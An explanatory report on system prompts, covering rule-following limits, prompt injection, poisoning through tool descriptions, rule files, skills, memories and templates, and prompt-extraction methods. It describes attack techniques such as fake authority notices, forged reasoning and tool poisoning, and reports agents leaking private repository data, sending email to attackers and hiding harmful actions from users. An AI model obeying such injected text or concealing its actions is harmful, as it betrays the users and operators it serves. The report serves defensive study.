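When rules conflict, the kind of rule seems to affect which one the models follow. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. These patterns held across all 15 models, but they may have nothing to do with which rule the developer cares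 about more. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites several papers in which stating priorities explicitly made behaviour more consistent, but also evidence that models sometimes follow the lower-priority instruction more reliably.

Anand and Chattaraj tested a fix that includes such priorities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each set of rules once, before use, as a numbered checklist. It grouped the rules by type, merged those that overlapped and noted which rule takes priority in a conflict. For sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised the follow rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 itself showed no reliable change (−1.2 points). Reordering the rules or adding extra words helped the weaker models less, so the rewriting seems to matter.

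Rewriting the rules had limited benefit, since GPT-5-mini still followed only 32% of them in sets of 20. It also lets the model that does the rewriting influence which rule takes priority. A developer who doesn't read the new version might not notice that a safety rule now ranks below a formatting rule.

### What a dropped rule means for a safeguard

A score that requires every rule to hold is too strict for a shop whose assistant occasionally forgets to use bullet points. It is also the wrong measure for the $100 refund limit. The shop needs to know how often the model keeps the limit when a customer asks for more than $100, with all the other rules in the prompt. The formula then gives the chance that the model keeps the limit through N such requests. If the model keeps it 99% of the time, the chance for 80 requests is about 45%, even if every customer is honest. Testing whether a longer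 prompt also makes deliberate attacks more successful requires separate experiments.

Adding harmless rules can weaken a safeguard elsewhere in the prompt. In Harada and colleagues' test, two leading models of the time largely stopped following a line-length limit when five style rules accompanied it, even though those rules didn't conflict with it. A shop that tests its refund limit and then adds a page of advice on tone can't assume the old result still holds.

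Giving a model more attempts helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. If they were, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt. With independent attempts, the largest gains in success rate would have been 51 to 54 percentage points, but they were 22 to 24 points, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. When models checked and revised their own replies, they could handle at most one more rule before their success rate fell below half.

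Retries also need a reliable way to recognise a good reply. For rules on tone or judgement, checking a reply could be as hard as following the rule. The refund limit is simple to check, because the refund function itself can reject any amount over $100, whatever the model outputs.

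## How does injected text override the system prompt?

A model can break the camping shop's $100 refund limit by accident, but a customer can also make it do so on purpose. Suppose a customer wants $400 for the torn tent and emails the shop some photos. Below the photos, the customer adds a fake notice from the shop's management granting full refunds on this kind of tent. The customer then opens a chat and asks the assistant to check the email and sort out the refund.

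The assistant calls the inbox search, and the application adds the email to the end of the context under the tool label. The model has to infer who wrote the notice. The label indicates tool output, but the wording suggests management. The model makes this inference as it computes probabilities for the next token, which the notice's label, wording and position can all affect. If the model ranks the notice above the refund rule, it writes a call for a $400 refund, and the application runs it. Otherwise, it hands the case to a human.

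The attack can therefore succeed because the model mistakes the notice for the management's words, or because it follows the notice despite correctly identifying it as part of an email. There is evidence for both explanations, and for the more basic problem that nothing in the model's design separates instructions from other text.

### No built-in separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure this separation. They treat a model g as having two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a probe x, a small unrelated task, to one input or the other:

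sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the model's possible replies differ between the two placements of the probe, and E averages this over many examples. A model that just joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe would change nothing.

To estimate the score, the team used GPT-4 to expand 30 handwritten tasks into a dataset of 9,160 examples, each with a word that shows whether the model carried out the probe. In one example, the model must classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. With the probe in the data, Microsoft's Phi-3 classified the passage and then answered "murder". None of the models tested separated the two inputs well.

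Text in a model's input can override the system prompt even when no attacker wrote it. In one example, Phi-3 ran an email client under an instruction never to act on requests in emails. A colleague emailed the user asking for a reply to confirm receipt, and the model sent one.

One likely cause is the way models represent text. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. A token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to data (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025, *ASIDE*). The word "refund" starts out with the same embedding in a shop's policy and in a customer's email, so the model has to work out from context which is an instruction and which is data.

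They tested this explanation by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that data and instructions differed from the first layer on. They trained the models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45% to 36% on another, compared with models that had only markers and a written explanation. The shared embedding therefore seems to be part of the problem, but many attacks still worked without it.

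### Why the SQL comparison breaks down

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that databases already make between commands and data. David C describes an instruction as something the database engine does, and data as something it stores or uses in a query. A language model processes instructions and data in the same way, so training it to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the model may not apply reliably.

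Blocking known attack phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers can reword them in endless ways. The shop also can't tell the model to ignore everything in an email. If the customer writes that they prefer an exchange to a refund, the assistant should take that into account, whereas a database never has to treat a customer's surname as a request.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. For example, a customer who can't issue refunds might trick an assistant into issuing one. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do. David C warns that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection, which peaked around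 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Judging the speaker by style

Ye and colleagues call it *role confusion* when a model attributes text to the wrong speaker because of how the text sounds. To measure this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They used the same passages of web text under each of five role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels.

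One experiment put user messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. In all four models probed, the internal state still looked mostly like that of user text. The probes gave a probability of 76% to 88% for "user" and never more than 20% for "tool".

Role confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's probe score for resembling user text was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The score still predicted success among framings that attributed the command to the same source.

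A framing could also make a command more persuasive in some other way, so this result alone doesn't prove that role confusion causes the failures. For stronger evidence, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added forged reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of a reasoning model's thinking. This worked about 60% of the time on six OpenAI models that almost always refused the plain requests. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

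Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. If so, the shop's assistant might reject a crude order to ignore its rules but accept a dull, well-written management notice. But the probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may track roles better.

### Weak ranking of instructions

Even a model that correctly identifies the customer's words may follow them instead of the shop's rule. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 one rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, one rule might require at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule in only 10% to 46% of replies,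 depending on the model.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system's rule over the user's instructions 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the tool results, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. Models that did well on one kind of conflict didn't always do well on the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tool results.

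The shop's refund limit restricts what the model may enter in a tool call. Models followed rules of this type in 91.5% of conflicts with users, but resisted only 76.7% of injections in tool results that tried to change such an entry. This suggests the false notice would be more dangerous in an email than in the chat.

Stricter wording makes a system prompt harder to override. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked the model to break it. Detailed warnings about tool results raised resistance to injections in those results from 63.4% to 76.2%, but made almost no difference for Qwen 3 235B.

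System messages usually come first and read like policy, so these tests can't show whether the system role itself gives a rule any authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these factors using nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. The same policy, with the same heading, was placed first in either the system message or a user message. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the policy took precedence less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message. This held in all 26 configurations, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points.

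When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models usually followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later one, which would favour an email that arrives after the shop's rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's policy when they acted at all. In tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of them mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the shop would rarely get a warning.

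One experiment suggests that a model can internally represent a conflict between system and user instructions and still follow the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but that its internal state predicted which instruction it would follow. Shifting that state in a particular direction increased how often it followed the system instruction from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered one small model and four conflicts, so it is weak evidence about other models.

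These explanations are compatible. Without a built-in separation, a model has to rely on cues such as labels, style and position, and an attacker controls the style. Training can still make the model rank instructions more reliably, as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3 suggests.

### Common types of attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. Many rely on false authority, as the management notice does. For example, some imitate a formal document that replaces the existing rules. Work by Geng and colleagues helps explain why attackers use false authority. According to Laddha and colleagues, it found that attributing a rule to a CEO influenced models more than putting it in the system message.

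Other attacks make it look as if the original task, or the text the model is processing, has ended. They may imitate the markers between messages, or include an acknowledgment of the genuine content followed by a new request. The model then continues as though the next turn had begun.

An attacker can also give the model a competing goal. Some competitors promised the model rewards or threatened it with shutdown. A subtler approach is to present the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so that the two don't appear to conflict. Other competitors told the model it was in a simulation with its own rules. One template of this kind worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes in wording.

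No strategy was reliable on its own. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, compared with 3.2% across all attempts. The average attempt combined about four strategies, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### How often do attacks succeed?

In the competition, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models. Its organisers included the security company Gray Swan AI, several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. For example, an agent might mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user.

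The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. The attacks that worked on Opus also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

A rate of 0.5% offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The real odds depend heavily on the target, since every attempt against Opus failed in 24 scenarios. Unlike most real attackers, competitors could also read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

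*INFUSE*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), used a fixed set of attacks instead of human competitors. Its agents worked on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, by running one command at a time in an isolated system. The researchers hid 56 attacks in places such as files, file names and terminal output. They recorded 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, 26,220 of them without a defence. A language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program separately checked for evidence such as stolen files or changed passwords.

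The table gives attack success rates without defences for some of the models.

| Model | Language-model judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
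| Average of all 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% |

Sonnet 4.6's low score is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. The judge also tended to miss successful attacks, compared with human reviewers. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as part of its task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work might not notice anything wrong. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

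Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable. The resulting rates are therefore useful for comparing the defences, but not for estimating risk across the full benchmark.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injections | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside text | 25.7% |
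| Rewording outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

Adding text to the prompt gave the best result. It also raised task completion by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. The two classifiers were built to catch harmful chat messages, which may explain why they missed so many commands hidden in files.

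The average in *INFUSE* is much higher than any rate in the competition, but the two measure different things. The competition counted every failed draft as an attempt and usually required the attack to stay hidden. *INFUSE* required no concealment and included several small, older models. The software around the model also affects the success rate. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% worked again.

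Neither study covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so the rates for newer models could be quite different. Both studies tested indirect injection, mostly against the user's task, so they don't directly measure how often a customer's chat message would override a rule in the system prompt.

### The GitHub issue

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an injection can expose private data without anyone breaking into a system. GitHub is a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Its connector lets AI agents use a person's account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Invariant Labs used this connector to attack an account it had set up for the test.

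The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted an issue asking for information about the game's author to be added to the project, including details from the author's other repositories. They presented this as a way to get the author more recognition.

The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent fetched the list, and the malicious text entered its context as a tool result. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

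By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, which might have stopped the leak, but Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the connector, and that the agent could see the private data because it was working through the user's own account.

Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The camping shop's assistant has all three, because it can read customer notes, reads emails from strangers and can send email.

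Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have blocked this leak regardless of how the model responded to the issue. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan the connector's traffic to and from public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan closes off a common way of stealing credentials, but it probably wouldn't have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad.

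## How can outsiders' text get into the system prompt itself?

A customer who hides a fake notice in an email has to repeat the attack in every conversation, and the notice has to outrank the shop's rules each time. An attacker who can write into the system prompt avoids both problems. Many people may be able to do this, because software usually assembles a large system prompt from separate pieces. *System Prompt Assembly*, a third-party analysis of leaked source code, describes how Claude Code builds its prompt from more than 15 sections. Part of the prompt is identical for everyone on the same version, and the rest depends on the user, project and session.

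| Way in | Who controls the text | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool's server | Until the developer disconnects the tool |
| Project rule file | Anyone whose change the project accepts | Until someone cleans the file and every copy of it |
| Installed skill | The skill's publisher | Until the user removes the skill |
| Saved memory | The model, based on what it has read | Until someone deletes the entry |
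| Shared prompt template | Whoever uploaded it | As long as the developer uses it |
| Direct edit | Staff, and software that can change the prompt | Until someone reverses the edit |

Some products load rule files and skills outside the system prompt. Outsiders' text in them can still do lasting damage because the agent rereads it in later sessions.

### How poisoning differs from an ordinary injection

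Guo and Cai introduced the term in *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025). Their threat model assumes the attacker can already change the system prompt and that users are honest. They tested ordinary and reasoning models on mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks. Poisoned prompts made the models give bad answers without any jailbreak, even when users asked for step-by-step reasoning, which normally improves accuracy. An October 2025 revision reports that the effect persisted over 500 turns and that a defence based on reminders failed.

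Developers want a model to follow its system prompt, so it isn't surprising that it does. The experiments therefore measure the damage an attacker can do once their text is in the system prompt, not how easy it is to put it there.

A poisoned system prompt can reach every user, while an ordinary injection affects only the conversation that contains it, unless the model saves it somewhere. If the camping shop's assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, a malicious line in the courier's tool description that works 1% of the time would succeed about ten times a day. A stranger's email with the same success rate would most likely fail in the one conversation that retrieves it.

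### Tool descriptions

In April 2025, a month before its GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs attacked the coding tool Cursor through tool descriptions, a method its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls "tool poisoning". The researchers connected Cursor to an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description instructed the agent to read the user's configuration file and a private key for logging in to other computers, and to pass both in an extra field of the tool call. It also instructed the agent to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

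The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the full contents of the extra field, so the user couldn't see the key.

In another experiment, the researchers connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a claim that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool, because the model reads all the descriptions together. The courier's description could likewise change how the camping shop's assistant sends emails or issues refunds in chats that have nothing to do with parcels.

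An MCP server can also change a tool description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends storing a checksum, a short code computed from the text, and rejecting any description that no longer matches. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, describes a scanner that requests a server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call. This can catch description changes within a session, but a stored checksum would also catch changes made a week later.

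Checksums don't help if the original description was malicious and the user couldn't see all of it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines invisible characters, which let a description carry text that the model receives but the person approving it can't see.

An injection can still fail in a trusted position. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that attacks written for tool results succeed much less often when moved into tool descriptions. This may be because the model reads a description before it has a task, but reads a result just as it is choosing its next step. Invariant Labs' text was better suited to a tool description because it was phrased as advice on using the tools.

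### Rule files

Many coding agents look in each project for a rule file that covers things like coding style and preferred libraries. Developers write these files themselves or download them from community sites, and outsiders can propose changes to those in open-source projects.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an attack on such files that Pillar Security developed. The researchers hid instructions in a harmless-looking rule file about web pages, using Unicode characters that a model can read but people can't see. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker-controlled site and didn't mention the script in its reply. The attack also worked on GitHub Copilot.

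GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes didn't show the hidden characters either, so a project's maintainers could approve the file without noticing them. From then on, the file would affect everyone who used a coding agent on the project. Copying the project to start a new one often copies the instructions too.

Cursor and GitHub both initially considered this the user's responsibility. Cursor kept that position after Pillar Security sent a more detailed demonstration. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps against invisible instructions, but a visible line that recommends a malicious library would look like an ordinary project rule.

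*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested something similar on Claude Code, using injected rules that directed the agent to a malicious software package. The researchers read 87 runs. In 22, the agent restated the rule and followed it, which was the most common way the attack succeeded. It refused because it was suspicious in 16 runs and silently ignored the rule in 11. In three, it identified the injection as an attack but complied anyway, apparently because the rule file seemed authoritative. Training a model to recognise attacks would not have prevented those three failures.

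### Skills

Skills often contain scripts as well as instructions. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), agents load skills in three stages. The agent typically sees a short description of every installed skill and opens the full instructions when a task needs them.

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added a line about running a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code asked for permission at several points, but after the researchers chose the option not to be asked again, it later ran the malicious script without asking. The attack worked whether the line was in the skill's description or in its full instructions.

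Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and found 82 (0.06%) that hid an attack behind a useful function. It checked only a sample of the flagged skills by hand, so it may have missed some.

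*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, the marketplace for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. Those skills made up about 20% of the marketplace.

Counts like these depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and a few large campaigns dominated the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub in *MalSkillBench* (2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an older copy of the same marketplace. It counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name, and its researchers didn't have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

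Automatic scans give even less reliable figures. According to *Context Matters* (2026), scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Either malicious skills are very common or the scanners raise many false alarms. Another widely cited figure, that 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, includes non-malicious skills with security flaws.

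*MalSkillBench* describes a malicious skill with a helper script that rewrites the agent's own prompt. If the script has already run, the new text could remain after the user deletes the skill, so deleting it may not end the attack.

### Saved memories

If an agent keeps notes, an attacker may be able to plant instructions in them without publishing anything. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested whether text, images and PDFs could get an agent to save a malicious rule in its memory, and whether that rule would affect a later session. The rule entered memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of attempts, depending on the agent and model. The success rate in later sessions ranged from 30.8% to 92.5%.

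Since 92.5% is higher than any of the rates for saving the rule, the later rate presumably covers only cases in which the memory was already poisoned. If so, the chance that both steps succeed is the product of the two rates, or between 19% and 72%. Plain text worked better than images or PDFs. In the later session, calendar tasks triggered the saved rule about nine times out of ten, more often than tasks involving email or shared documents.

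*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested similar two-step attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that keeps files about its user and past work. The researchers planted a false business habit or a false trusted contact in these files, then sent a message meant to make the agent act on it. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

Splitting the attack this way makes it harder to investigate. In the camping shop, a customer could plant the false refund exemption in March and ask for $400 in June, in a conversation that looks ordinary. An investigator would need a record of which conversation produced the note.

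### Shared prompt templates

Developers can also download complete system prompts from marketplaces such as FlowGPT. Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, showed how an attacker could write one that works normally except on chosen questions. The attacker looks for a prompt p that minimises the sum of two losses:

p* = arg min [ L_adv(p) + L_benign(p) ]

L_adv is low when the model gives the attacker's preferred answer to the chosen question, and L_benign is low when it answers other questions correctly. A language model first drafts and revises candidate prompts. A program then tries small changes, such as typos and synonyms, to the most influential words and keeps the changes that reduce the total. This requires no access to the model's internals and costs about $2 per question.

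In one test, the goal was to make a model fail a trivia question that it normally answered correctly. The score, out of 100, measured how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct ones. With the poisoned prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 52 on rephrased versions of the chosen questions, compared with 99 with a handwritten prompt. On other questions it scored 71, slightly above the handwritten prompt's 68. A developer who tried the template on general questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

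The attack was less precise on some other models. Llama 2 13B's score on questions outside the chosen set fell from 85 to 67, a drop that careful testing might reveal. GPT-3.5 Turbo still did better on the chosen questions than on the rest.

Four automatic checks of the text, including one by GPT-5, each flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts. Correcting the typos barely weakened the attack in a test on DeepSeek 7B. But Pham and Le tested mostly small models, used only single-turn conversations and didn't check whether people would spot the poisoned prompts, so the danger to a product with a current model is uncertain.

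### The Grok incident

Someone with access to the prompt can change it without tricking anyone. In May 2025, the Grok chatbot's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one in which a user asked about a baseball player's salary.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quoted in full, gave the cause as an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer.

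xAI didn't identify the person or describe the change in detail. It did promise new checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. Grok also blamed a "rogue employee" when a user asked, but this is not independent evidence, because a model has no record of who edits its prompt.

It was the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that in February, Grok had briefly censored sources about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved change. In a since-deleted post that Willison reproduced, he added that the employee had thought the change would help. A review process therefore has to stop well-meant edits as well as sabotage.

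After the May incident, xAI also promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. But by July the published text didn't match what the model received, so outsiders couldn't rely on it to check changes.

An attacker who takes over the software that assembles a prompt could also change it for every user. Some developers let a program revise the prompt in response to ratings or comments, so anyone who can manipulate that feedback has some influence over the prompt.

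### Which role the text receives

Products differ in how much authority they give to added text. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, "output styles", which can change the agent's whole role, go into the system prompt. Text that the user appends with a command-line option goes there too. The project's rule file, CLAUDE.md, is instead sent as a user message right after the system prompt, according to Anthropic. In April 2026, however, Anthropic's help page still counted the file as part of the system prompt, and it is unclear whether the company changed the product or corrected the description.

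The lower role protects the provider's rules much better than it protects the user. If the model ranks instructions as intended, a malicious CLAUDE.md can't override Anthropic's rules, but it can still contain any request the user could make. For a coding agent, that includes requests to install packages and edit files.

Application developers may not control the whole system prompt either. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date when he used it through OpenAI's API, even after he supplied his own system prompt. OpenAI was apparently adding a hidden prompt.

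Newer interfaces let an application add system instructions during a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Claude treats such a message as coming from the application's operator and ranks it above the user's messages. Several recent models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, accept these messages, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes the same feature on Amazon Bedrock. One advantage is that the application can update its instructions without paying to process the earlier conversation again.

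This also gives developers more chances to put untrusted text in a system message by mistake. Suppose the camping shop's application sends a system message whenever an order changes, and the message includes the customer's delivery instructions. Anything the customer typed there would then carry the shop's authority.

The test version of a related Anthropic feature lets these messages add or remove tools. As a safeguard, a message can refer only to tools the application has already declared, so it can't introduce a new tool with a description of its own.

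### More authors, not just more tokens

The number of people who can poison a prompt depends on how many authors it has, which need not follow its length. If a prompt contains text from k outside authors, and each independently has probability q of being malicious or compromised, the chance that at least one is bad is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

At q = 1%, one outside author gives a 1% chance and twenty give about 18%. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens, so the camping shop could add 10,000 tokens of its own refund policy without changing k, while a one-sentence customer note would increase k by one. A single bad author can be enough, as Invariant Labs' email experiment showed.

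The number of installed items is also an imperfect guide to risk, because several may come from the same publisher, and whoever takes over that publisher's account could change them all. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 skills from 2,392 publishers. The average publisher had 4.1 of these skills on one marketplace, skillsmp, and 1.7 on another, ClawHub.

Longer prompts often have more authors, since each new outside tool comes with its own description. But shortening a prompt doesn't necessarily remove any authors. When Anthropic cut Claude Code's main instructions by over 80%, it removed its own text, and text from a user's third-party tools, downloaded skills and project rule files could still enter the prompt.

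## How are system prompts extracted, and how much does a leak matter?

Extracting a system prompt requires none of the access that poisoning one does. The prompt is in the context whenever the model writes a reply, so anyone who can chat with the model can try to extract it.

A language model has no separate place for text that it should use but not quote. It applies the camping shop's refund limit by generating text from a context that contains the limit, and it can copy the rule from that same context. Models also copy text constantly, for example when they quote an email or correct a paragraph.

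Developers often add an instruction to keep the prompt secret. This makes a refusal more likely, but the model can miss the instruction, like any other rule in the prompt, or follow a user's request instead. The instruction is also hard to apply, because the model has to judge in each reply how much explanation is too much. If a customer asks for $400, a helpful assistant explains that it can't approve more than $100, which discloses part of the prompt.

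### From handwritten requests to adaptive agents

The early leaks from GPT-3 and Bing Chat came from people typing requests by hand. Some attackers ask for the prompt openly or claim to be a developer. Others disguise the request as an ordinary task, such as translating or reformatting the text above. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites two large surveys of such weaknesses. In 2023, researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable, including some that leaked their prompts. A 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, found that 92.2% were vulnerable to extraction.

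Later methods automated the work. Raccoon, from 2024, sends the target a set of handwritten requests. PLeak, from the same year, automatically searches for an effective query on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then sends that query to the target. This works only to the extent that the two models share a weakness. A third method trains a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the target's output, without ever asking for the prompt.

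Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, replaced the fixed list with an agent that chooses its next move from the results so far. The agent, JustAsk, has 14 techniques that need one message and 14 that extend over several. One of the longer ones starts with a harmless question about the assistant's principles and asks for slightly more each time. JustAsk picks the technique s with the highest value of:

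UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ)

r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours techniques that the agent has barely tried. After 20 attempts, a technique that worked in 5 of 10 tries would score 1.27, while one that failed its only try would score 2.45, so the agent would try the second one again. The techniques themselves don't change during an attack.

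To compare the methods, Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed three attempts. They scored each extraction by its similarity to the true prompt, with a maximum score of 1.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Reconstruction from output | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
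| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

The old catalogue of handwritten requests did best on three of the four models, though its lead on Claude was very small. JustAsk did better on GPT-4o, the hardest target, but it needs several attempts to learn. On Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 0.756 after three attempts and 0.889 after ten, while an agent that made a plain request scored about 0.80 however many times it tried.

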